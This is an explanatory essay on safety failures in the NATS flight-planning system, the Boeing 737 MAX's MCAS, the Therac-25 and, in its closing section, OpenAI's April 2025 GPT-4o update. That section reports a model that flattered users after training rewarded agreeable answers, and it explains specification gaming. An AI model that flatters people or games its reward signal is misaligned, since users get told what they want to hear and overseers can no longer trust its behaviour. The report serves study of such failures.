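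The program raised an exception and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. The two systems had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, but they ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. As with Ariane, the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures.

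Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the program handled about 800 in a busy hour. Restarting the program did not help, because the system that delivered the plans kept the troublesome one at the front of its queue and sent it again each time the program reconnected. More than four hours passed before engineers from the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, worked out that they had to remove that plan. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

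Stopping was a much better choice here than on Ariane 5. Air traffic managers can keep aircraft on the ground, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure, but a rocket in flight cannot safely fly without guidance. NERL defended the shutdown by arguing that the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The CAA's panel still thought the design should have provided a better way to isolate data that could stop the system. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that its designers should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary.

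Unlike Ariane's inertial units, the British program did not meet its specification. NERL had asked for it to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the supplier missed the necessary logic when writing the code. The program had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination.

In June 2024 NERL discovered that the original 2018 version of the program would have survived. That version lacked the same logic, but a separate check would have detected the nonsensical result and sent the plan to staff for manual processing. The supplier substantially rewrote the software in 2021 and left that check out. The rewrite illustrates why Ariane's engineers had been wary of changing software that worked, because it removed a safeguard that NERL did not know it had.

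## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: assumptions about how pilots would react

Boeing's engineers expected 737 MAX pilots to recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and respond within about four seconds. This false assumption contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, much as a false assumption about the rocket's trajectory led to the loss of Ariane 5. A sensor also gave false readings on both 737 MAX flights, so "every component met its specification" fits this case less well than it fits Ariane's inertial units.

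Most of the evidence comes from three official documents. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on internal Boeing records and severely criticizes both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had approved the aircraft. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities. The summary that the FAA (2020) published when it cleared the aircraft to fly again deals mainly with the repairs.

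### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing chose to fit the 737 with larger, more efficient engines instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low on the ground, so the new engines had to go higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The nose tended to rise further, and the control column felt lighter in the pilot's hands than US rules allow. If the angle becomes too great, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift.

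Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control software function that worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. When the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This made the control column feel heavier, as the rules required. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight and switched to the other on the next.

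The FAA describes MCAS as a way to give pilots the required feel in conditions the aircraft rarely meets. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not rule out that MCAS and related functions were also protecting the aircraft from stalling. This matters because, under accepted guidance, a single failure should not be able to activate a stall protection system.

### Repeated activation in numbers

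MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed, where the stabiliser has less effect, one activation could move it by up to 2.5 degrees over about 9.3 seconds. Pilots could move it back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS reset when they released the switches. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again by a fixed amount, regardless of the stabiliser's position.

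With the flaps up, the pilots' switches moved the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees per second, so pilots needed 12.5 seconds to undo a 9.3-second MCAS activation. The table shows the total nose-down movement at the end of each activation, and the time since the first one began. It assumes low speed, a pilot who responds only when an activation has finished, and a stabiliser that does not reach the end of its travel.

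| Pilot's response after each activation | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps the trim switch | 2.5° at 9 s | 5.0° at 24 s | 7.5° at 38 s |
| Trims nose-up for 3 s | 2.5° at 9 s | 4.4° at 27 s | 6.3° at 44 s |
| Trims nose-up for 12.5 s | 2.5° at 9 s | 2.5° at 36 s | 2.5° at 63 s |

A pilot who completely reversed each activation would never face more than 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement from MCAS. A pilot who used the switch only briefly would be worse off than one who never touched it, because using the switch reset MCAS, which would otherwise have moved the stabiliser only once. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the column became too heavy to move.

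Pilots could also disable MCAS with two cutout switches between the seats, but these cut off the electric trim as well. The pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

### How the requirement grew

The original version of MCAS was designed for tight turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. The g-force is not high in a normal climb, so a false angle reading alone should not have activated this version. Even if it had, the stabiliser would have stopped moving after just over two seconds, assuming the later rate of 0.27 degrees per second.

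Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Both changes were reasonable, since near a stall there may be no extra g-force to detect, and a slow aircraft needs more stabiliser movement for the same effect. But the redesign removed two protections against a bad sensor. It also meant that a stabiliser movement made at low speed would stay in place and have a stronger effect if the aircraft then dived and gained speed.

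Boeing had earlier built a more cautious version of MCAS for a military refuelling tanker. According to the House committee, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. The pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column. Boeing left these safeguards out of the 737 MAX, which needed them. Ariane's engineers had made the opposite mistake by keeping an old feature that the new rocket did not need.

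Boeing's engineers asked the right questions about the new version of MCAS. In December 2015, before the redesign, one of them had asked whether a single bad sensor could mislead the system. On 13 June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. Two days later the same engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately". Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. He or she was told that it probably was not, although a pilot who kept struggling against MCAS might gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

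At a meeting on 22 June, participants agreed to adjust the threshold so that MCAS would interfere less in the manoeuvre the test pilot had flown. They also discussed a falsely high sensor reading, and concluded that other systems would also react to it, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. They considered MCAS "small" compared with these and saw "no need to redesign". Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one. The last row of the table supports that judgment, but only for a pilot who fully reverses every activation.

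### A safety analysis that depended on the pilots

US practice limits how often a failure may occur according to the harm it would do. A "major" failure, which noticeably adds to the crew's work or reduces safety margins, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would be likely to destroy the aircraft. Designers are also not supposed to let any single fault cause a catastrophe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in more extreme manoeuvres.

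Those ratings allowed Boeing to use one sensor, and they depended on how quickly pilots would react. The usual assumption was that a pilot would take one second to recognise a problem and three more to act. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabiliser by 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should easily overcome. If the pilot took ten seconds, MCAS would have completed the full 2.5 degrees. Under the original 0.6-degree limit, the pilot's speed hardly affected the size of one activation, because the movement would have ended before anyone was expected to act. After the redesign, the movement stayed near one degree only if the pilot reacted quickly.

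Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slower. In a 2012 simulator test, the stabiliser ran away during a tight turn. One company test pilot, working with a colleague, dealt with it in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether they should raise the rating in case not all pilots recognised the problem quickly enough. Boeing did not raise it. Between 2015 and 2018, six versions of an internal Boeing document described four seconds as "typical" while also recording the slower result. The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

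The test was small and involved a more extreme manoeuvre than either accident flight, so it cannot show what proportion of airline pilots would need ten seconds in an ordinary climb. But if one of two professional test pilots missed the assumed time in a simulator, Boeing had good reason to test the assumption on ordinary crews.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for flight tests, which tells test pilots to wait before correcting a fault they know is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported using it for airline pilots, and several that gave evidence against doing so. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

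Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault for which they already had a procedure. A bad angle-of-attack sensor produces other symptoms, such as the stick shaker and false readings of speed and height. According to the NTSB, neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests examined how pilots would respond to all of these together. Participants in the June 2016 meeting had treated the other warnings as a reason not to worry about MCAS, but on the accident flights those warnings made the real problem harder to identify.

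Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The engineer who wrote about the 2012 test had asked whether the response would be quick enough "with pilot training/knowledge" of the system. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign in March 2016, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. One of Boeing's main aims for the aircraft was to avoid costly simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737, and staff had worried since 2013 that presenting MCAS as new would mean more training and more scrutiny.

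The Joint Authorities Technical Review also objected to part of the probability calculation. To meet the "hazardous" limit of 10⁻⁷, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by 10⁻³, the chance that the aircraft would be in extreme conditions. The system then needed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁴. The reviewers thought that engineers should use the factor of 10⁻³ to choose flight tests, not to justify a less reliable system. In both crashes, though, the false reading set off MCAS soon after take-off, in normal flight, where Boeing had rated the failure "major", so the assumption about pilots contributed more to the accidents than this calculation did.

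Few people could see the whole chain. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated some of its certification papers to describe the low-speed version of MCAS, and that the detailed assumptions were in internal documents that the FAA did not receive. Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX told the House committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

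### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Mechanics had recently fitted a left angle-of-attack sensor that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Its false reading set off the stick shaker and caused errors in the speed and height displays. Once the flaps were up, it also set off MCAS, which activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

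The same aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew with no warning could work out what was wrong. The NTSB concluded that neither that crew nor the crews of the two accident flights had responded as Boeing assumed. The earlier flight showed that pilots could survive the fault but not that they would recognise it within seconds, so the two views are compatible.

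On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines three days later.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS activated four times. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew used the cutout switches but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. Electric trim was later working again, and MCAS made one last nose-down movement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. The procedure worked best if the crew first used electric trim to bring the stabiliser back, and the reviewers wanted the manual to stress this more.

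Investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor gave false readings. In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults, which they traced to manufacturing defects in the aircraft. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, said the evidence instead indicated that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor's external vane and broken it off. The NTSB also thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance in the report.

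The answer affects how we judge Boeing's manufacturing but hardly changes how we judge MCAS, because designers have to expect both kinds of fault. The House committee cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds had damaged these sensors on US aircraft.

### Which parts met which specifications?

In both crashes, a component failed to meet its specification. The Lion Air sensor was miscalibrated, and the Ethiopian sensor gave false readings whichever account of the cause is right. The software was also defective because it tied the warning that the two angle sensors disagreed to an optional display. Boeing had intended the warning to work on every MAX, but it did not work on more than 80 per cent of them.

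The case for MCAS itself is better. It received a high angle reading and moved the stabiliser at the rate, by the amount and after the pause that its designers had chosen. (Some writers therefore call it a misaligned algorithm, a reading that a later section examines.) But the same internal document that recorded the pilots' reaction times also listed requirements for MCAS, including these two:

> "MCAS shall not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane."

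> "MCAS shall not interfere with dive recovery."

The House committee concluded that MCAS had violated both requirements. The second has no exceptions, so its violation is hard to excuse on the grounds that neither requirement mentions false sensor data and that a requirement for a function normally assumes sound inputs. When a congressman asked about the second requirement, John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, said that the aircraft had gone into an unrecoverable dive "when the MCAS wasn't trimmed out, as we assumed it would be".

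MCAS therefore met its detailed design but breached requirements that Boeing had set for it. Mars Polar Lander's program had also satisfied one document and breached another, but in that case the key prohibition was left out of the document the programmers used. Boeing did include its prohibitions in the document that specified MCAS. They were too general to serve as tests, however, because "objectionable" is open to wide interpretation. An engineer could have made them testable by asking whether an ordinary crew could recover from a dive while one sensor was reading falsely high.

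The colleague who wrote that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty may have been thinking of faults like a broken circuit. The FAA explains that the unit that processed the sensor's signal could detect a broken circuit and would then stop marking the data as valid. But it could not detect a bent vane or a bad calibration, so it passed on those false readings as valid. The reply would have been right about a broken circuit but wrong about the kind of fault that brought down the Lion Air aircraft.

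Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the fault in one second and act within three more. This resembled a component's specification, but it was a domain assumption, because writing it down could not make pilots react that fast. Training can make such an assumption more likely to hold, and a simulator can test it. Boeing did neither for this fault with ordinary crews and the full set of warnings.

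Reviews differed on whether the whole aircraft complied with the rules. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of FAA regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure, and could not work out how Boeing had shown compliance with one rule on automatic flight. It also warned that as systems grow more complex, complying with every rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

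### The redesign, and what the rules now require

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with new software and mandatory pilot training. The main changes to MCAS reverse the choices described above.

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The difference was about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and reached about 59 on the Ethiopian one.
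- It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and using the trim switch no longer resets it.
- It stops before the stabiliser has moved so far that the pilots could not control the aircraft with the column alone.

With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is right, so it turns MCAS off when they disagree. This is acceptable because the 737 MAX needs MCAS only in unusual manoeuvres, whereas Ariane 5 could not fly without its inertial units.

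The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is a better remedy than estimating reaction times more accurately, because the design then depends much less on the estimate.

Changing the general rules took longer. In 2001 an advisory group had recommended a new rule on system safety assessments, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to hurry. In December 2020 Congress passed a certification law that, among other things, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the crew. The FAA published its rule on safety assessments in August 2024. It requires that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable and not result from a single fault.

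Manufacturers generally have to meet the rules in force when they apply for approval, so in 2026 the older wording can still govern designs submitted before the new rule took effect. But the new rule's ban on single faults covers only failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic, and Boeing had classed this one as "major" because it expected pilots to react in time. The rule doesn't specify how quickly manufacturers can assume pilots will react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had separately recommended that manufacturers justify the reaction time they assume for each failure, taking into account all the warnings that would be sounding.

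## Therac-25, 1985–1987: old software without the old interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It relied on software for protection that AECL's earlier machines got from *interlocks*, devices that physically prevent a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. Boeing made a similar choice years later, when it left safeguards from its military tanker out of the 737 MAX's version of MCAS. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation.

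Nobody held an official inquiry. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had little direct information about how AECL developed its software, and their explanation of the faults relies on the company's own description of its code.

### One machine, two beams

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. Electrons can treat shallow tissue directly. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fired them at a target, which gave off X-rays.

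In electron mode, magnets swept the beam across the treatment area to spread it to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter called a flattener made the X-rays uniform. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that the electron beam had to be about 100 times stronger than in electron mode to deliver a comparable dose. The computer put the right equipment in the beam's path by rotating a turntable. (MeV, a million electron volts, measures the energy of each electron.)

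| Turntable position | In the beam's path | Intended beam |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Scanning magnets and a chamber that measures the dose | Weak, 5–25 MeV |
| X-ray | Target, flattener and another measuring chamber | About 100 times stronger, 25 MeV |
| Field light | A mirror, and a lamp that shows where the beam will fall | None |

If the strong beam came on with the turntable in either of the other two positions, it reached the patient without passing through the target or flattener. Any machine that combines the two modes has this hazard. Manufacturers traditionally guarded against it with electromechanical interlocks. AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

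### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people exposed, though a small area can tolerate more. The doses below are estimates. When clinics later recreated the faults, the dose varied greatly between machines.

| Date and clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software fault |
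|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Probably the counter |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Probably much lower | Skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Data-entry race |
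| April 1986, Tyler | 4,000–25,000 | Brain injury; died after three weeks | Data-entry race |
| January 1987, Yakima | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April | Counter |

The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen. The console displayed "verified" and "beam ready", so she turned the beam on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

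A sheet attached to the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The console showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of the 202 requested and displayed the problem as a "treatment pause", which the operator could clear with one key. She pressed it, and the machine fired again as the patient was trying to get off the table. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

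The reading was low because the intense beam had saturated the measuring chambers, which then registered only a fraction of the dose. At Hamilton, the operator had pressed the same key four times because the display showed "no dose."

Operators had good reason to see these messages as a nuisance. The manuals did not explain the malfunction codes, and one therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that she had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

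After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers replied that it could not. After the Hamilton accident, the engineers suspected one of the small switches that detected the turntable's position. They could not reproduce the fault, but they redesigned the switch system and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". AECL admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

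Three months after that repair, the first Yakima patient developed striped burns. The hospital wrote to AECL, which replied in February 1986 that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused them, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had believed AECL. According to the physicist at Tyler, AECL also told him in March, eight months after the Hamilton accident, that it knew of no overdoses. The company suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, the clinic returned the machine to service on 7 April, and the second Tyler accident happened four days later.

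The number of deaths depends on how one counts patients who already had cancer. Four of the six patients are known to have died by the end of April 1987. Leveson and Turner attribute both Tyler deaths to the overdoses and the Hamilton death to cancer. They write that the second Yakima patient died of complications related to his overdose, but he was already terminally ill, and his family's lawsuits alleged that he had died sooner than he otherwise would have. The overdoses therefore clearly caused two deaths and probably caused a third. A set of class slides based on Leveson's *Medical Devices* lists three deaths and three other patients permanently harmed, which counts the Hamilton patient among the injured. Official records do not settle the count. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the FDA's recall databases did not record the total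 deaths and injuries associated with a product.

### Tyler: an edit that only half the machine registered

The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. They eventually found that the overdose occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could trigger it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

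The program ran several tasks side by side, and they exchanged information through shared variables. One task read the treatment mode and positioned the turntable. Another read the same mode, looked up the beam settings and adjusted the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. Simplified from the pseudocode in the investigation, the second task worked like this:

```
look up the beam settings for the chosen mode and apply them
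watching = true
for each bending magnet:
    set the magnet
    wait for it to settle; meanwhile:
        if watching and the operator has changed the mode:
            start again
    watching = false
if the operator has reached the bottom of the screen:
    go on to the next phase
```

The program should have executed `watching = false` after setting the last magnet, but it did so after the first, so the task ignored any later edits. The Tyler accidents happened as follows.

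1. The operator enters X-ray mode and reaches the bottom of the screen.
2. The beam task applies the X-ray settings and sets the first magnet.
3. While it is setting the others, the operator moves up, changes the mode to electrons and returns to the bottom.
4. The turntable task reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The beam task finishes without registering the change, and the program goes on to the next phase.

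The machine was now set to produce the X-ray beam with the turntable in position for electrons. The cause was a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the relative timing of two processes. If the operator made the change while the first magnet was settling, the program started again with the right settings, but if she made it a few seconds later, only half the machine changed. The program allowed one task to change a shared variable after another task had tested it but before that task had acted on the result.

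AECL moved the misplaced line. It also fixed a related fault, in which the program recorded whether the cursor had ever reached the bottom of the screen rather than whether it was still there.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding such faults. Ed Miller of the FDA pointed out that these machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident, and that a test is unlikely to include the right keystroke at exactly the right moment. Experienced operators were more likely to type fast enough to trigger the fault. Before installing the first machine, AECL had also made entry faster by letting operators copy existing values with repeated presses of the return key, because they had complained that entering a prescription took too long.

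### Yakima: a check that disappeared every 256th time

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. Before turning on the beam, he gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable into position for X-rays.

During setup, a routine ran several hundred times and added 1 to a variable on each pass. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 reset it to 0. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass.

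The operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment. The program did not detect that the turntable was still in the field-light position, and it turned on the full 25 MeV beam with only the mirror in the way. The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If the routine ran at that rate, the program skipped the check for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds.

AECL corrected the error by making the routine set the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1. The programmer had used a counter to store what was only a yes-or-no value.

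### What the Therac-20 had

AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-20, which also offered both modes. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. He had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses because of the same software fault as at Tyler.

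On the Therac-20, the software error was only a nuisance, because separate circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and prevented the beam from turning on. The Therac-20 was built around a machine that hospitals had already used without a computer, and its software only made that machine more convenient to use. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware protection.

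In K, S ⊢ R, let R be the requirement that no patient receives the strong beam unless the target and flattener are in place. On the Therac-20, K included the fact that independent circuits would keep the beam off if the equipment was set wrongly. For faults those circuits covered, R followed from K whatever the software did, and S could be as weak as "set the machine up as the operator asks". That fact was no longer true of the Therac-25, so S needed a new clause, such as "turn the beam on only while the turntable matches the beam settings".

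Nobody is known to have written that clause. One programmer developed the software over several years, and an FDA reviewer complained in 1986 of an "apparent lack of documentation on software specifications". AECL did know in general terms that the software had taken over safety functions, since the program included a turntable check. But its engineers had also borrowed routines from the Therac-20 for electron mode, and the company's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of this until after the accidents. He could hardly have asked whether those routines were good enough for a machine without the old circuits. (Ariane 5's engineers also reused software without rechecking what it depended on.)

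According to the Online Ethics Center, an educational website, the Therac-25 avoided rigorous FDA testing because AECL declared it equivalent to existing technology, partly on the ground that its software was based on software already in use. The software's history therefore counted in its favour, even though AECL had removed the hardware interlocks that had made its faults harmless.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 should have revealed the change. Its fault tree left out programming errors on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL assumed that a computer goes wrong only through faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. On that basis, it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure. AECL could have included "the software sets the beam for one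 mode and the turntable for the other" as an event, even without a probability, and someone would then have had to ask what prevented it.

### Did the software meet a specification?

The claim that every component met its specification is weakest for the Therac-25. The program contained code to detect edits but missed one, and it skipped its turntable check at regular intervals. Even without a written specification, it is clear that the programmer intended something else. Leveson and Turner call the accidents "fairly unique in having software coding errors involved", since most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in requirements.

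Leveson nevertheless treats the Therac-25 as a failure of the whole system. She first argues in *Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995), an appendix to her book *Safeware*, that correcting each flaw as AECL found it did not solve the machine's safety problems. The history supports her less clearly than this suggests. After Tyler, AECL's immediate remedy was to tell clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The permanent changes had not reached Yakima by January 1987, and an AECL manager told the FDA that they would have prevented the accident there.

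But those changes included new hardware as well as corrected software. Correcting only the Tyler fault would have left the one-byte counter unchanged. The switch repair after Hamilton is a better example of a failed patch, since the company completed it at Yakima in September 1985 and the first overdose there followed in December. In early 1987 the FDA learned of two more software features that could expose patients to unintended radiation, one of which made certain editing keys start the beam.

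The final repairs followed Leveson's reasoning. AECL corrected the known faults. It also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did, and an interlock to confirm that the target and flattener were in place for X-rays. Canadian regulators and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had asked in 1985 for an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL had not installed one. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain anyone had found every software problem, but was confident that the new hardware and software protection would prevent catastrophe.

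Her second argument concerns the missing documents. Software without a specification cannot fail to meet one, but this makes the claim untestable for the Therac-25, not true. The missing specification also weakens Leveson's statement that the software was "highly reliable" because it worked tens of thousands of times before overdosing anyone. Without a specification to measure reliability against, we can say at most that overdoses were rare.

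Three decades later, Leveson (2017) put more weight on context in *The Therac-25*. She argued that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because the same flaws that killed people on the Therac-25 were not dangerous on the Therac-20. She found that engineers were still replacing hardware protection with software, and that most standards still focused on whether a program satisfies its requirements instead of whether the requirements are safe. She wanted to shift effort from the first question to the second.

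The Therac-25 supports Leveson's point about context better than her advice about effort, because a careful review of the code against the programmer's evident intentions could have found both the misplaced line and the counter. Leveson also reports that in every software accident she had studied, somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. Such assessments can therefore mislead, but a sample of only accidents cannot show how often they do.

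The fault at Yakima in 1987 was a component failure rather than a flaw in the requirements, because AECL's program already had the check it needed and failed to carry it out. At Tyler, the misplaced line of code was also a component failure, but a second omission mattered as much. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software ever compared the turntable's position with the beam settings actually in force. The turntable check that failed at Yakima would presumably not have helped, because it compared the turntable with the prescribed treatment, and at Tyler both were set to electrons. AECL needed to add the missing comparison to the specification when it removed the old circuits.

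## GPT-4o, April 2025: a model that did what its training rewarded

AECL apparently never wrote a specification that the Therac-25's software could breach. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a published rule against flattering users, with worked examples, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The updated model flattered users anyway, although it had done well in most of OpenAI's tests and users in a trial had preferred it. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after the release began.

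### Four things a model could meet

At least four things could count as a language model's specification. The first is the behaviour its developers want, much of which they have never written down. The second is a document that describes part of that behaviour, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The third is the training objective, which scores part of it. The fourth is the set of tests the model must pass before release, which sample its behaviour on a limited range of questions and users.

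In 2018 safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew a similar distinction with three levels. The *ideal specification* is what the designers want, the *design specification* is the objective they give the system, and the *revealed specification* is what the system actually does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally it does so within a certain time and without breaking anything. The designers might give it a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. That formula doesn't penalise breaking the mug, so a robot that slammed it down in the right place could still get full marks.

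The training objective is the design specification. A behaviour document falls between the ideal and design specifications, because people write it in ordinary language and someone still has to turn it into scores. Release tests estimate the revealed specification, but only for the behaviour they measure.

Alexander (2018) remarked in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, that the gap between what designers want and what they get is not confined to software, and that machine learning only provides new ways to produce it.

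### What changed, and who noticed

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company mainly blames too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, it explains how it trains and tests its models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which adds details that OpenAI left out.

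To make an update, OpenAI starts from a model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, the answers are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. OpenAI weights each signal, and the combination shapes how the model behaves.

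The April update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

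Most of the tests before release looked good. OpenAI ran the model on standard sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees who said that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

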